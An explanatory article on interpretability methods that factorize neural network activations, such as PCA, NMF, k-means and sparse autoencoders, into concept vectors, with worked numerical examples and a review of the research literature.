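# Matrix Factorization of Neural Network Activations for Finding Concepts

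## How a layer's activations become a matrix

Matrix factorization of activations is a family of methods for finding what a neural network has learned to detect in its inputs. An analyst feeds the network many inputs, usually photographs, and collects the numbers that one layer produces for each input into a large table. An algorithm then approximates that table by the product of two much smaller ones. One holds a few patterns that recur across the inputs, and the other gives the amount of each pattern in every input. Often a pattern matches something a person can recognise, such as fur or a stretch of grass, and the analyst interprets it as a concept the network has learned. The mathematics is older than deep learning, and researchers had used one variety of it to separate sound sources, cluster documents and recognise faces before Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied it to the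 activations of image classifiers in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*.

### From a photograph to class scores

The methods and their vocabulary developed around image classifiers. A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit, or neuron. In the network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied in *Zoom In*, each unit computes a linear combination of the previous layer's outputs (it multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the products) and then applies a ReLU. ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its outputs are therefore never negative, a property that one of the main factorization methods depends on.

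A convolutional network runs the same detectors at every position of a grid over the image. Each detector is a channel, with one activation per grid position. A unit is strictly one channel at one position, but researchers often use "unit" for the whole channel. The layer's output is therefore a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet classifiers, in which the grid shrinks as the number of channels grows. The 18-layer version goes from 56 × 56 positions with 64 channels to 7 × 7 positions with 512. Versions with 50 layers or more also end on a 7 × 7 grid, but with 2,048 channels.

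Next comes global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its mean over the 49 positions and so leaves 512 numbers per image. A final linear map turns these into class scores, one for each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which such networks usually train:

score of class c = b_c + w_c1 m_1 + w_c2 m_2 + … + w_c512 m_512

Here m_j is the mean of channel j, w_cj is a learned weight and b_c is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so doing them in either order gives the same score. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) weighted the channels at each position before averaging, which gave them a map of the places in the image that raise a given class score.

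### Why a direction and not a unit

Studying a layer one unit at a time works for many units, but not all. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many units with a recognisable meaning, in both classifiers and networks that generate images. Many other units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no subtle feature common to the three. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), computing an ideal image for one hidden unit kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Language models also have polysemantic units. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects several findings, including that neurons in one small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable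 patterns on average.

The alternative to a single unit is a direction in activation space. If a layer has 512 channels, its output at one position is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction there is a list of 512 weights. A single unit is the special case with one weight of 1 and the rest zero. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them, and suggested that the meaning is in the space as a whole. That is probably too strong, since *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites work in which the directions of units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. But matching concepts better than a random direction does not make a unit the best direction available.

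A layer can end up with mixed units in two ways, and the milder is rotation. Suppose a layer of two units stores two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units then vary with both features, but the features remain separate, and rotating the axes recovers them.

The other is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue placed 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. When only red is present, with strength 1, the reading along the red direction is 1 and the readings along green and blue are −0.5 each, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the colours are recovered exactly. When red and green are both present with strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This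 error is called interference, and superposition is worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks but called it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Units that respond to several features are not enough to show superposition, because rotation also produces them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the overlap of feature directions and by whether a decoder can still read each feature back. The difference between rotation and superposition matters for factorization because a method that requires perpendicular concept vectors can undo only a rotation. It cannot recover three colours from a plane, since a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions.

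In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find a direction for a concept that somebody has already named, such as "striped". They collect example images of the concept (30 from a search engine were enough in some experiments) and a second set of random images, and record the layer's activations for both. Then they train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Any set of images yields such a vector, meaningful or not, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and test whether the concept's measured effect on a class stays consistent. They also use the vector to rank images and inspect the top results. When they ranked pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

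An analyst who names concepts in advance needs a labelled set for each one and cannot find a concept nobody thought of. Factorization first finds directions in unlabelled activations, and the analyst names them afterwards, though some directions may not have a name.

### Building the table

The last convolutional layer of the 18-layer ResNet outputs a block of 7 × 7 × 512 numbers for each photograph. The block has 49 grid positions, each with a list of 512 numbers. Stacking these lists as rows for 100 photographs gives the activation matrix A, of size n × p, with n = 100 × 49 = 4,900 rows and p = 512 columns.

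Collins and colleagues call such a matrix a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows does not affect the factorization. The algorithm receives no information about which rows were neighbours or came from the same photograph, so the analyst records this separately and uses it at the end to return the results to their original positions.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) also uses one row per position. The other option is to pool each image by averaging its 49 rows into one, which gives a 100 × 512 matrix for the same photographs. Pooling a whole photograph mixes the dog's activations with the lawn's, so *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) crops sub-regions from the images, resizes each to full size, runs it through the network and pools the result. Ten crops per photograph would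 give 1,000 rows.

Using one row per position preserves location without extra computation and needs only one pass of the network per image. But a unit deep in the network draws on a region of the photograph much larger than its own grid cell, so a row can carry traces of things outside that cell. A crop excludes its surroundings, but it also gives the network an unusually framed picture. Fel and colleagues justify this by pointing out that modern classifiers train on crops anyway. They object that rows per position lead to localized concepts, with grass at the top of an image counting as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This is hard to reconcile with the shuffling property, since a factorization of these rows can separate the two patches of grass only if the network gives them different sets of 512 numbers.

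A third arrangement does tie concepts to positions in the image. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole block into one vector, which here would have 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 entries. A stripe in the top left corner then occupies different coordinates from one in the bottom right.

### Two smaller matrices

The factorization replaces A by a product:

A ≈ UVᵀ

In this notation, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, use, V is the dictionary. It has p rows and k columns, and each column is a concept vector, a direction in the same 512-dimensional space as the activations. U is the code, with n rows and k columns. Row i of U holds the amounts of the k concept vectors that add up to row i of A:

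a_i ≈ u_i1 v_1 + u_i2 v_2 + … + u_ik v_k

If v_1 stands for fur and v_4 for grass, a position on the edge of a dog might be represented as 3.1 v_1 + 0.4 v_4, with all other coefficients zero. For k = 10, the two matrices hold 49,000 + 5,120 numbers, about 2% of the 2.5 million in A, so UVᵀ only approximates A. The reconstruction error is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A − UVᵀ, divided by the same quantity for A.

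More than one pair of U and V satisfies the equation. For example, doubling a column of V and halving the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged. Pairs with the same product can also differ much more drastically, and the methods impose different constraints to choose among them. The papers also use different notation, so V means the dictionary in one and the activation matrix in another.

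| Quantity | Symbol | Collins and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matrix | A | A | V | A |
| Code | U | H | S | U |
| Dictionary | V | Wᵀ | Pᵀ | W |
| Number of concepts | k | k | c′ | r |

### Showing a concept vector to a person

A reader can't interpret a column of 512 numbers directly, so every method needs a way to turn it into pictures. The usual way is to sort the inputs by their values in a column of U and show the highest-ranked ones. In CRAFT, these are the image crops with the largest values for the concept. If they all show saw blades, the analyst labels the concept "saw blade".

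When each row stands for one position, the same column of U also gives heat maps. Collins and colleagues reshape its 4,900 entries (for a batch of the size above) into one hundred 7 × 7 maps and enlarge each to the size of its photograph by interpolation. The maps are coarse, with blobs that roughly cover an ear or a leg. Zhang and colleagues pick the images with the highest concept scores, rescale their heat maps to run from 0 to 1, and highlight only the areas above 0.5.

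One can also synthesize an image by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations point as strongly as possible along the vector. Olah and colleagues value this method for single units because it adds only what raises the activation, whereas real photographs may include incidental content, such as lawns in all the top examples for a dog unit. Photographs show how the unit behaves on ordinary inputs and can reveal a second kind of input that activates it. The same reasons for using both methods apply to directions.

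Experiments can test whether people understand such a display. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, who showed participants nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least. The unit's score was the share of participants who then picked the correct image. Even for a unit with a high score, a verbal label would not be exact. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a classifier with several detectors for floppy ears, which differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the phrase "floppy ear" doesn't capture these differences.

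### What the analyst decides beforehand

The analyst's choices before any algorithm runs determine much of what it can find, starting with the choice of input images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factorizes the activations of a single image, and the resulting groups can't be used for another image. Fel and colleagues describe the more common practice of factorizing one class at a time, which gives each class its own dictionary. Combining images from all classes gives one shared dictionary, but its limited number of concepts may not include those specific to a rare class. The images for a class such as "shovel" can be either those that people labelled "shovel" or those that the network classifies as shovels. CRAFT uses the network's classifications because its purpose is to explain the network, and using only correctly classified images would hide the network's mistakes.

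The layer must also be chosen. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to parts and objects. Zhang and colleagues use the last layer before pooling because the classifier is linear from there on, and a concept has the same effect on a score at every position and in every image. Fel and colleagues accept this argument only in part. A classifier has to represent images of the same class similarly by its final layers, which may merge distinct concepts, so they return to earlier layers when a concept appears to mix several. Experiments can inform the choice, but no layer is right for every purpose.

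The remaining choices are the form of the rows and the number of concept vectors, k. Zhang and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 50 in steps of five. Too small a k forces unrelated things into one vector, while a large k can split a concept across several vectors and gives a person more to inspect. Reconstruction error alone cannot determine the right k, because adding a concept vector never increases the error of the best possible fit.

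### What the linear form assumes

Writing A as UVᵀ assumes that each concept is a fixed direction, the same in every image, that the amount of a concept is a single number, and that concepts combine by addition. Fel and colleagues prefer this form because it is easier to understand, but that reason is more about readers than about networks. There is a better argument for it at the penultimate layer, the last one before the linear map to the class scores, because the network's next step there is to take weighted sums of the activations.

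The assumption is less reliable in earlier layers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling up a layer's activations may switch some units in later layers on or off. Doubling a concept vector therefore may not double its effect, and may produce a different kind of effect.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that networks often represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes, which methods that look for straight lines can only approximate. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 suggest what such a shape would look like. Each detector in a family responds to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover the full 360 degrees. A factorization could return such a family as several separate columns of V, and nothing in the equation would indicate that they form a ring.

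## One equation with different constraints

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues wrote the main methods for finding concepts, as of 2023, as a single problem:

minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖² over U and V, subject to a constraint

The quantity to minimize is the total squared error. The general name for this problem is dictionary learning. Fel and colleagues list four constraints:

| Method | Codes (U) | Dictionary (V) |
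|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | unrestricted |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | unrestricted | perpendicular columns of length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | output of a neural network applied to A, with few non-zero entries per row | unrestricted |

Textbooks usually present k-means as a clustering algorithm that sorts n points into k groups to minimize the squared distances to the group means. It can also be written as a factorization in which the columns of V are the k means and the single 1 in each row of U marks that row's group. ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction; Ghorbani et al., 2019) uses k-means to find concepts in the activations of image segments. Zhang and colleagues considered both PCA and NMF, and CRAFT uses NMF.

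### Three rows worked by hand

A layer with three units and a set of three inputs is enough to show what the constraints do. Suppose the first photograph shows a dog, the second a lawn, and the third a dog on a lawn, with these activations:

- dog: (2, 1, 0)
- lawn: (0, 1, 2)
- dog on lawn: (2, 2, 2)

The squared entries add up to 5 + 5 + 12 = 22. The third row is the sum of the other two, so k = 2 concept vectors can reproduce the whole matrix.

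The singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard computation behind PCA, returns the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), written without scaling them to length 1. The first raises every unit equally and could be labelled "everything". The second is half the difference between the dog row and the lawn row, so its label would be "dog rather than lawn". PCA subtracts each column's mean before the decomposition. Here that gives the same two directions in the opposite order, because subtracting the means removes most of the "everything" direction.

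NMF returns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), which are "dog" and "lawn". K-means has only two groups, so it must merge two of the three different rows. Merging "dog on lawn" with either of the others gives the smallest error. If it is merged with "dog", the mean is (2, 1.5, 1), and the squared error is 1.25 for each of the two rows. The total squared error is 2.5 out of 22, which is a reconstruction error of 34% after taking the square root.

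| Row of A | SVD code | NMF code | k-means code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| lawn (0, 1, 2) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dog on lawn (2, 2, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

K-means cannot represent an image as containing two concepts, which Fel and colleagues call its main limitation. In its favour, they point out that every reconstruction is a cluster centre and so stays close to activations the network produces.

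SVD and NMF both reconstruct A perfectly but produce different concepts, so reconstruction error can't show which set describes the network better, and neither can anything else in A. The answer depends on how the rest of the network uses the activations. If the next layer subtracts unit 3 from unit 1, it uses exactly SVD's "dog rather than lawn" quantity. If it has separate detectors for dogs and for lawns, NMF's pair describes it better.

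### Rotation ambiguity

The two perfect answers belong to an infinite family. Let R be any k × k matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying by R and then by R⁻¹ changes nothing, so

UVᵀ = U R R⁻¹ Vᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ)

UR is a new code and R⁻¹Vᵀ is a new dictionary (transposed). Their product is still UVᵀ, so the error is the same. In the example, the R with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) converts the SVD codes in the table into the NMF codes. Its inverse has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the new dictionary vectors are the sum and difference of the SVD vectors: (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0), and (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, −1) = (0, 1, 2).

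This is usually called rotation ambiguity, although R may also stretch and shear. With k = 10 concept vectors, R has 100 free entries. Ten of them only rescale the vectors, which is harmless, but the other 90 change the concepts.

A constraint rules out most choices of R. Every combination of the two NMF vectors has the form (2a, a + b, 2b), which has no negative entries only if a and b are both non-negative. Any other non-negative pair in that plane would therefore lie between "dog" and "lawn", and reproducing them would require negative codes. In this example, non-negativity leaves only one answer, up to order and scale, but on other data it can leave many.

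The constraint listed for PCA does not determine V by itself, because perpendicular columns of length 1 remain so after any rotation within their plane. Rotating the SVD vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.41, −0.09) and (−0.09, 0.41, 0.91), which satisfy the constraint, reconstruct A perfectly and almost match "dog" and "lawn". PCA finds "everything" only because it also requires the first vector to account for as much of the squared activation as possible, and each later vector to account for as much of the remainder as possible.

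Each constraint is a hypothesis about how the network arranges its concepts. K-means assumes that every input shows one concept in one fixed amount, NMF that concepts only add to the activations, and PCA that concepts are perpendicular and their amounts uncorrelated. Fel and colleagues doubt that PCA's assumptions suit the last layers when all the images come from one class, since the network has pulled their activations close together. Each algorithm returns k vectors without any warning even when its hypothesis is false, and the error may still be very low.

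### Where NMF meets k-means

Fel and colleagues describe NMF as a relaxed form of k-means, and say that adding the constraint VVᵀ = I (the identity matrix) would make the two equivalent. The constraint can't be right as written, because V has a row for each of the p units and a column for each of the k concepts. VVᵀ is therefore a p × p matrix of rank at most k, which cannot equal the identity when there are fewer concepts than units.

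Swapping the order to VᵀV = I makes the problem solvable, but the solutions group units rather than images. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if no unit has a non-zero weight in both, so each unit belongs to at most one concept, but an image can still mix several. In the example, the best such dictionary has one vector for units 1 and 2 and another for unit 3 (or the mirror image). Its squared error is 0.92, and "dog on lawn" contains both vectors.

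The mix-up probably comes from notation. Fel and colleagues cite a conference paper, *On the equivalence of nonnegative matrix factorization and spectral clustering* (2005). The longer version, *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means — Spectral Clustering* by Ding, He and colleagues (2005), stores each data point as a column, so the factor that has to be orthogonal is the code. In the notation used here, the condition is UᵀU = I. If U has no negative entries and its columns are perpendicular, each row has at most one non-zero entry, so each image belongs to one group. *Spatially Coherent Clustering Based on Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) stores data points as rows, as here, and also requires the columns of the membership matrix U to be orthogonal.

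Orthogonal codes alone still don't give k-means. The proof by Ding and colleagues also assumes every entry of the code is 0 or 1. *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering* (Pompili, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) separates the two conditions. K-means requires all the non-zero entries in a column of U to be equal. Without that requirement, each image can have its own amount of its group's vector, and the problem becomes a weighted version of spherical k-means, which groups points by direction and ignores their length. The weighting gives longer rows more influence on the group's vector.

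In the example, orthogonal NMF also merges "dog on lawn" with one of the other rows, but it gives "dog on lawn" 1.74 times as much of the shared vector as that row. The squared error falls from 2.5 to 1.55.

This could matter a lot for activations. A strong and a weak response to fur point in the same direction but differ in length, so k-means may put them in different groups. Pompili and colleagues tested the effect on 450 synthetic points in six clusters. Each point was a random multiple of its cluster's centre plus noise of a fixed size. Orthogonal NMF recovered the clusters more accurately than k-means or spherical k-means, which is expected because the data were built to match its assumptions.

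Ordinary NMF lets an image belong to several groups at once, which Ding and colleagues call soft clustering. They argue that it still keeps the columns of U nearly perpendicular, but they minimize an upper bound instead of the quantity itself. In the three-row example, the two code columns, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), are only 60 degrees apart. Their experiments are better evidence for the connection with clustering. On photographs of faces and on handwritten digits, many NMF vectors resembled whole faces or digits, much as cluster centres would.

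### Two methods missing from the list

Independent component analysis (ICA) also writes A as UVᵀ, and it assumes that the amounts of different concepts vary independently. It fits the common problem only loosely. Once the analyst has chosen a k-dimensional subspace, every invertible R gives the same squared error, so minimizing the error can't help choose the concepts. ICA chooses them using a separate measure of statistical independence. Independence is a property of the whole distribution of codes, and three rows are far too few to estimate it.

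Classical sparse coding fits much better, though it uses a penalty where the other methods use a hard constraint. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give its usual form, which in the present notation is

minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in U)

with non-negative codes and concept vectors of length at most 1. The number λ sets how much extra error the analyst accepts in return for smaller codes. Without the limit on length, the algorithm could avoid the penalty by shrinking U and enlarging V.

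With all vectors scaled to length 1, and negative codes allowed for comparison, the penalty is 9.76λ for the SVD answer and 8.94λ for the NMF answer, so sparse coding selects "dog" and "lawn" over the SVD vectors. However, sparse coding can use more concept vectors than the data has dimensions, and adding one for "dog on lawn" lowers the penalty to 7.94λ. Storing a frequent combination as a separate concept can therefore reduce the penalty even when its parts are already in the dictionary.

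### When only one answer is left

A dictionary is identifiable if the assumptions leave only one possible dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations. Each model in the framework consists of a distribution over the concepts and a rule, which may include noise, for mixing them into activations. Two models can produce identical activations from different concepts.

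Their main theorem turns the problem into finding the overlap of two sets: all transformations of the concepts that the assumptions about the distribution permit, and all those that the assumptions about mixing permit. Only a transformation in both sets can turn one acceptable answer into another, so if the overlap contains only reorderings, the concepts are unique apart from their order.

In ICA with at most as many concepts as units, linear mixing alone permits any invertible R. Assuming that the concepts are independent and have unit variance leaves only rotations and reflections. These can't be ruled out if the concepts follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. If at most one concept is Gaussian, Squires and Ravikumar conclude that only relabelling remains, although flipping a concept's sign also satisfies these assumptions.

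Sparse dictionaries need a different condition, based on the spark of V, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Suppose each input uses at most s concepts. If two different codes gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries and would combine those columns of V into zero. A spark above 2s makes this impossible, so each activation has only one code with at most s concepts. Squires and Ravikumar use this condition to recover the classical result that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if the spark is above 2s and the codes range over all combinations of s concepts.

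Any p + 1 vectors in p dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if s is at most half the number of units. For a layer with 512 channels, the limit is 256 concepts per input. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition, so the framework's guarantee doesn't apply to them. This is consistent with a finding cited by Squires and Ravikumar that training the same autoencoder from different random starting points can produce very different concepts.

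These results assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the activations, which would require unlimited data. They don't guarantee that an algorithm will find the unique answer, and that answer is of little use if the network violates the assumptions behind it.

### Cones, points and labelled concepts

The template can also take in methods where people name the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a fixed list of labelled concepts and then computes the class from those scores. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, observe that these scores are never negative and that each concept has a vector of weights in activation space. They compare bottlenecks with unsupervised dictionaries through the concept cone, which is the set of all non-negative combinations of the concept vectors:

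cone(V) = { α_1 v_1 + … + α_k v_k : every α_j ≥ 0 }

Rocchi and colleagues claim that all the unsupervised methods on their list have non-negative codes, but the list includes a method with an orthonormal dictionary, and the claim is false for PCA. In the example, "lawn" has an SVD code of −1 for the second vector, so it lies outside the SVD cone. The NMF cone contains all three rows.

Rocchi and colleagues aim to choose between sparse autoencoders that reconstruct equally well. They propose that in a good dictionary, each labelled concept's vector should be a combination of a few of the dictionary's concept vectors, with non-negative weights. They treat the labelled concepts as a partial reference because people choose and annotate them imperfectly. They report that dictionaries matched the labelled concepts best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

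A poor match is weak evidence against a dictionary, because a column of V is what a concept adds to the activations, while a bottleneck's vector is a set of weights for detecting the concept. In the example, the weights (½, 0, 0) give exactly the right amount of "dog" in all three rows, but they lie outside the cone of "dog" and "lawn", so a correct dictionary would fail the test with this detector. It would pass with the weights (2, 1, 0), which separate the two photographs with a dog from the one without if the threshold is 3.

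A cone has no outer limit, because doubling any activation inside it gives another activation inside it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that treat concepts as points. These methods use non-negative codes that add up to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of a few landmarks. K-means is the extreme case, with one landmark per input. A weighted average of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) cannot equal (2, 2, 2), which would need its own landmark. For a ring like the one formed by the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a method based on directions needs a group of vectors whose combinations contain the whole ring. A method based on points can place landmarks around the ring and recover its shape by identifying which landmarks are neighbours.

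Archetypal analysis, which Rocchi and colleagues add to the list, constrains the dictionary by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) uses the same idea in convex NMF. It also develops semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative and allows data of either sign. In the example, both NMF vectors meet the averaging requirement because they are rows of A. The SVD vector (1, 1, 1) also meets it, as the average of "dog" and "lawn", but (1, 0, −1) doesn't.

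### The geometry behind an encoder

For the sparse autoencoder, Fel and colleagues require a network to compute the codes from the activations. They note that this form also covers PCA and k-means, since both compute codes as a function of the activations. If the network could compute any function, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, because it would only force identical rows of activations to have identical codes. They trained a network with three layers and ten outputs, using ReLU to keep the codes non-negative and sparse, and did not constrain V.

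Most sparse autoencoders have a far simpler encoder, which multiplies a row of A by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies one non-linear function. This is enough for the three-row example, where the weights (½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½) followed by ReLU produce the NMF codes exactly. But in general such an encoder can't compute the best sparse code for every input, which limits what the autoencoder can find.

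Hindupur and colleagues describe the non-linear function as a projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest one in a permitted set. ReLU gives the nearest vector without negative entries. TopK, another common choice, gives the nearest non-negative vector with at most a fixed number of non-zero entries. Hindupur and colleagues then derive the region of activation space in which each concept is active, and therefore the arrangement of concepts that the encoder can separate.

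With ReLU and JumpReLU (a variant that also sets small positive values to zero), a concept is active on one side of a flat boundary. Both therefore require that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. For example, if a layer represents small, medium and large objects by increasing amounts of a single direction, a flat boundary can isolate "large" or "medium and large", but not "medium" alone.

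TopK keeps only the largest concept activations and sets the rest to zero. The region where each concept is active is a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin, so the encoder separates concepts by angle. It can form some boundaries that aren't flat, but it can't separate concepts that differ only in strength. TopK also keeps the same number of activations for every input, although concepts may need different numbers of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent truth along one direction and the days of the week as a circle in a plane.

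They tested these predictions on synthetic data and real activations, and encoders missed concepts whose arrangement broke the encoders' assumptions. Their own autoencoder, SpaDE, allows for both curved boundaries and varying dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed. Since they designed SpaDE around the same two properties as the tests, its success shows that a mismatch between an encoder's assumptions and the arrangement of concepts does harm where it exists. It is much less certain how often real networks arrange their concepts in these ways, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that a complete answer "remains elusive".

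## Principal and independent component analysis of activations

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, and independent component analysis (ICA) both describe a layer by the directions along which its activations vary. PCA ranks these directions by variance. ICA usually starts with a PCA, rescales the components to have equal variance, and then chooses new directions by the shape of the resulting distribution.

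### Computing principal components

The analyst first centres the activation matrix by subtracting each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero. The next step is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred matrix:

A_c = P Σ Qᵀ

P and Q each have perpendicular columns of length 1. Σ is diagonal, with singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. The first k columns of Q form the dictionary V, and the code is U = A_c V. Adding the column means to UVᵀ gives the reconstruction. The variance of the activations along the jth concept vector is σ_j²/n, and the columns of the code are uncorrelated.

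By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to A_c in squared error than the one built from the k largest singular values. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, σ_(k+1)² + σ_(k+2)² + … + σ_p². Every product UVᵀ with k concept vectors has rank at most k, so neither NMF nor k-means can achieve a lower squared error than PCA on the data used for the fit.

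The guarantee covers only the product UVᵀ, so the rotation ambiguity remains. If σ_k is larger than σ_(k+1), the guarantee determines a k-dimensional subspace, but not the concept vectors within it. It also weights all squared error equally, whether or not the network uses the part of the activation that PCA discards.

### Reading components as concepts

Principal components and their codes usually have entries of both signs. Collins and colleagues object that positive and negative entries cancel when components combine, which makes a single component hard to interpret. In the three-row example, the SVD represented the lawn as "everything" minus "dog rather than lawn". Fel and colleagues add that a reconstruction from a few components can contain negative activations, which a ReLU layer never produces.

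Many layers of language models have both positive and negative activations, but even there, the two ends of a component need not be opposite in meaning. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines ten components from each of three language models and identifies the words that each end makes more likely. The words for the positive ends were related to reasoning, such as "rationale", while those for the negative ends were a mix of agreement words, such as "indeed", and fragments of programming code.

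PCA's perpendicular vectors cause a different problem. Suppose a layer stores fur and grass along directions 60 degrees apart, and their amounts vary independently and equally. The direction of greatest variance lies halfway between the two. PCA returns "fur and grass together" and, with a third as much variance, "fur rather than grass", but the layer uses neither direction for a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, makes the same objection, since features in real networks correlate or partly overlap.

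PCA can also miss a feature that is always present. If every photograph of a dog shows a head, and the layer responds equally strongly to each one, subtracting the column means removes the head's contribution to the activations. Fel and colleagues give this as a reason why PCA may not treat the head as important to the class "dog". Skipping the centring only partly helps, because the first singular vector of non-negative activations is then usually close to their mean, which blends the head with everything else the photographs share.

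The head reappears when the analyst factorizes many classes together, because some of the photographs lack it. Fel and colleagues accept that perpendicular components can be useful in that setting. PCA also takes little compute and has no random starting point, so it returns the same vectors for the same matrix every time, apart from their signs, as long as the variances differ.

That makes PCA repeatable, but the components can still depend heavily on the sample. Fel and colleagues found that they changed more between subsets of the images than the vectors from k-means or NMF did. This may be because, when two components have similar variances, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way within their plane. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) makes a modest case for using PCA on language models to find dominant directions and form hypotheses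 before using a more advanced decomposition, which seems reasonable.

### Two uses of variance

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts by applying SVD to pooled activations of ImageNet photographs in Inception V3, an image classifier. They don't mention centring the activation matrix. They then re-ranked the singular vectors for each class, because a direction with high variance may have little influence on the prediction. For each image, they multiplied the activation's component along a vector by the slope of the class output in that direction. They averaged these products over the class and measured how many standard deviations the average lay above that of the other classes.

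Graziani and colleagues then checked whether each singular vector represented a single concept. They took the images whose activations projected most strongly onto the vector and clustered those activations. If they found more than one cluster, they replaced the vector with the mean activation of each cluster. The top vector for "police van" responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to dogs' chests. Clustering split it into a vector for the police logo and another for dog fur. The new vectors need not be perpendicular, although the researchers had originally assumed that perpendicularity would keep the concepts separate. Most singular vectors in the layer they examined needed no splitting, whereas many individual units had two or more clusters.

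To test whether the concepts were coherent, thirty people were shown highlighted regions from four images of one concept and one image of another. They picked out the intruder 88% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The test had only ten questions, so the result is weak evidence about the concepts as a whole.

In another experiment, Graziani and colleagues set to zero the layer weights matching the largest entries of a concept vector, which for the class "lionfish" were 204 of 2,048 weights. Removing the top five concepts lowered accuracy on validation images from 76.2% to 67.6%, while zeroing random weights lowered it to 73.4%. The selected weights matter more than random ones, but zeroing them also removes anything they contribute to other concepts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a direction.

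With language models, an analyst can choose the rows so that most of the variance concerns the research question. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the characters that three chat models can play. The researchers prompted each model to act as 275 characters, such as a bard or a consultant, and generated 1,200 answers per character. They averaged the activations over each character's answers, which removed much of what was specific to individual questions. They kept separate averages for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 rows, depending on the model.

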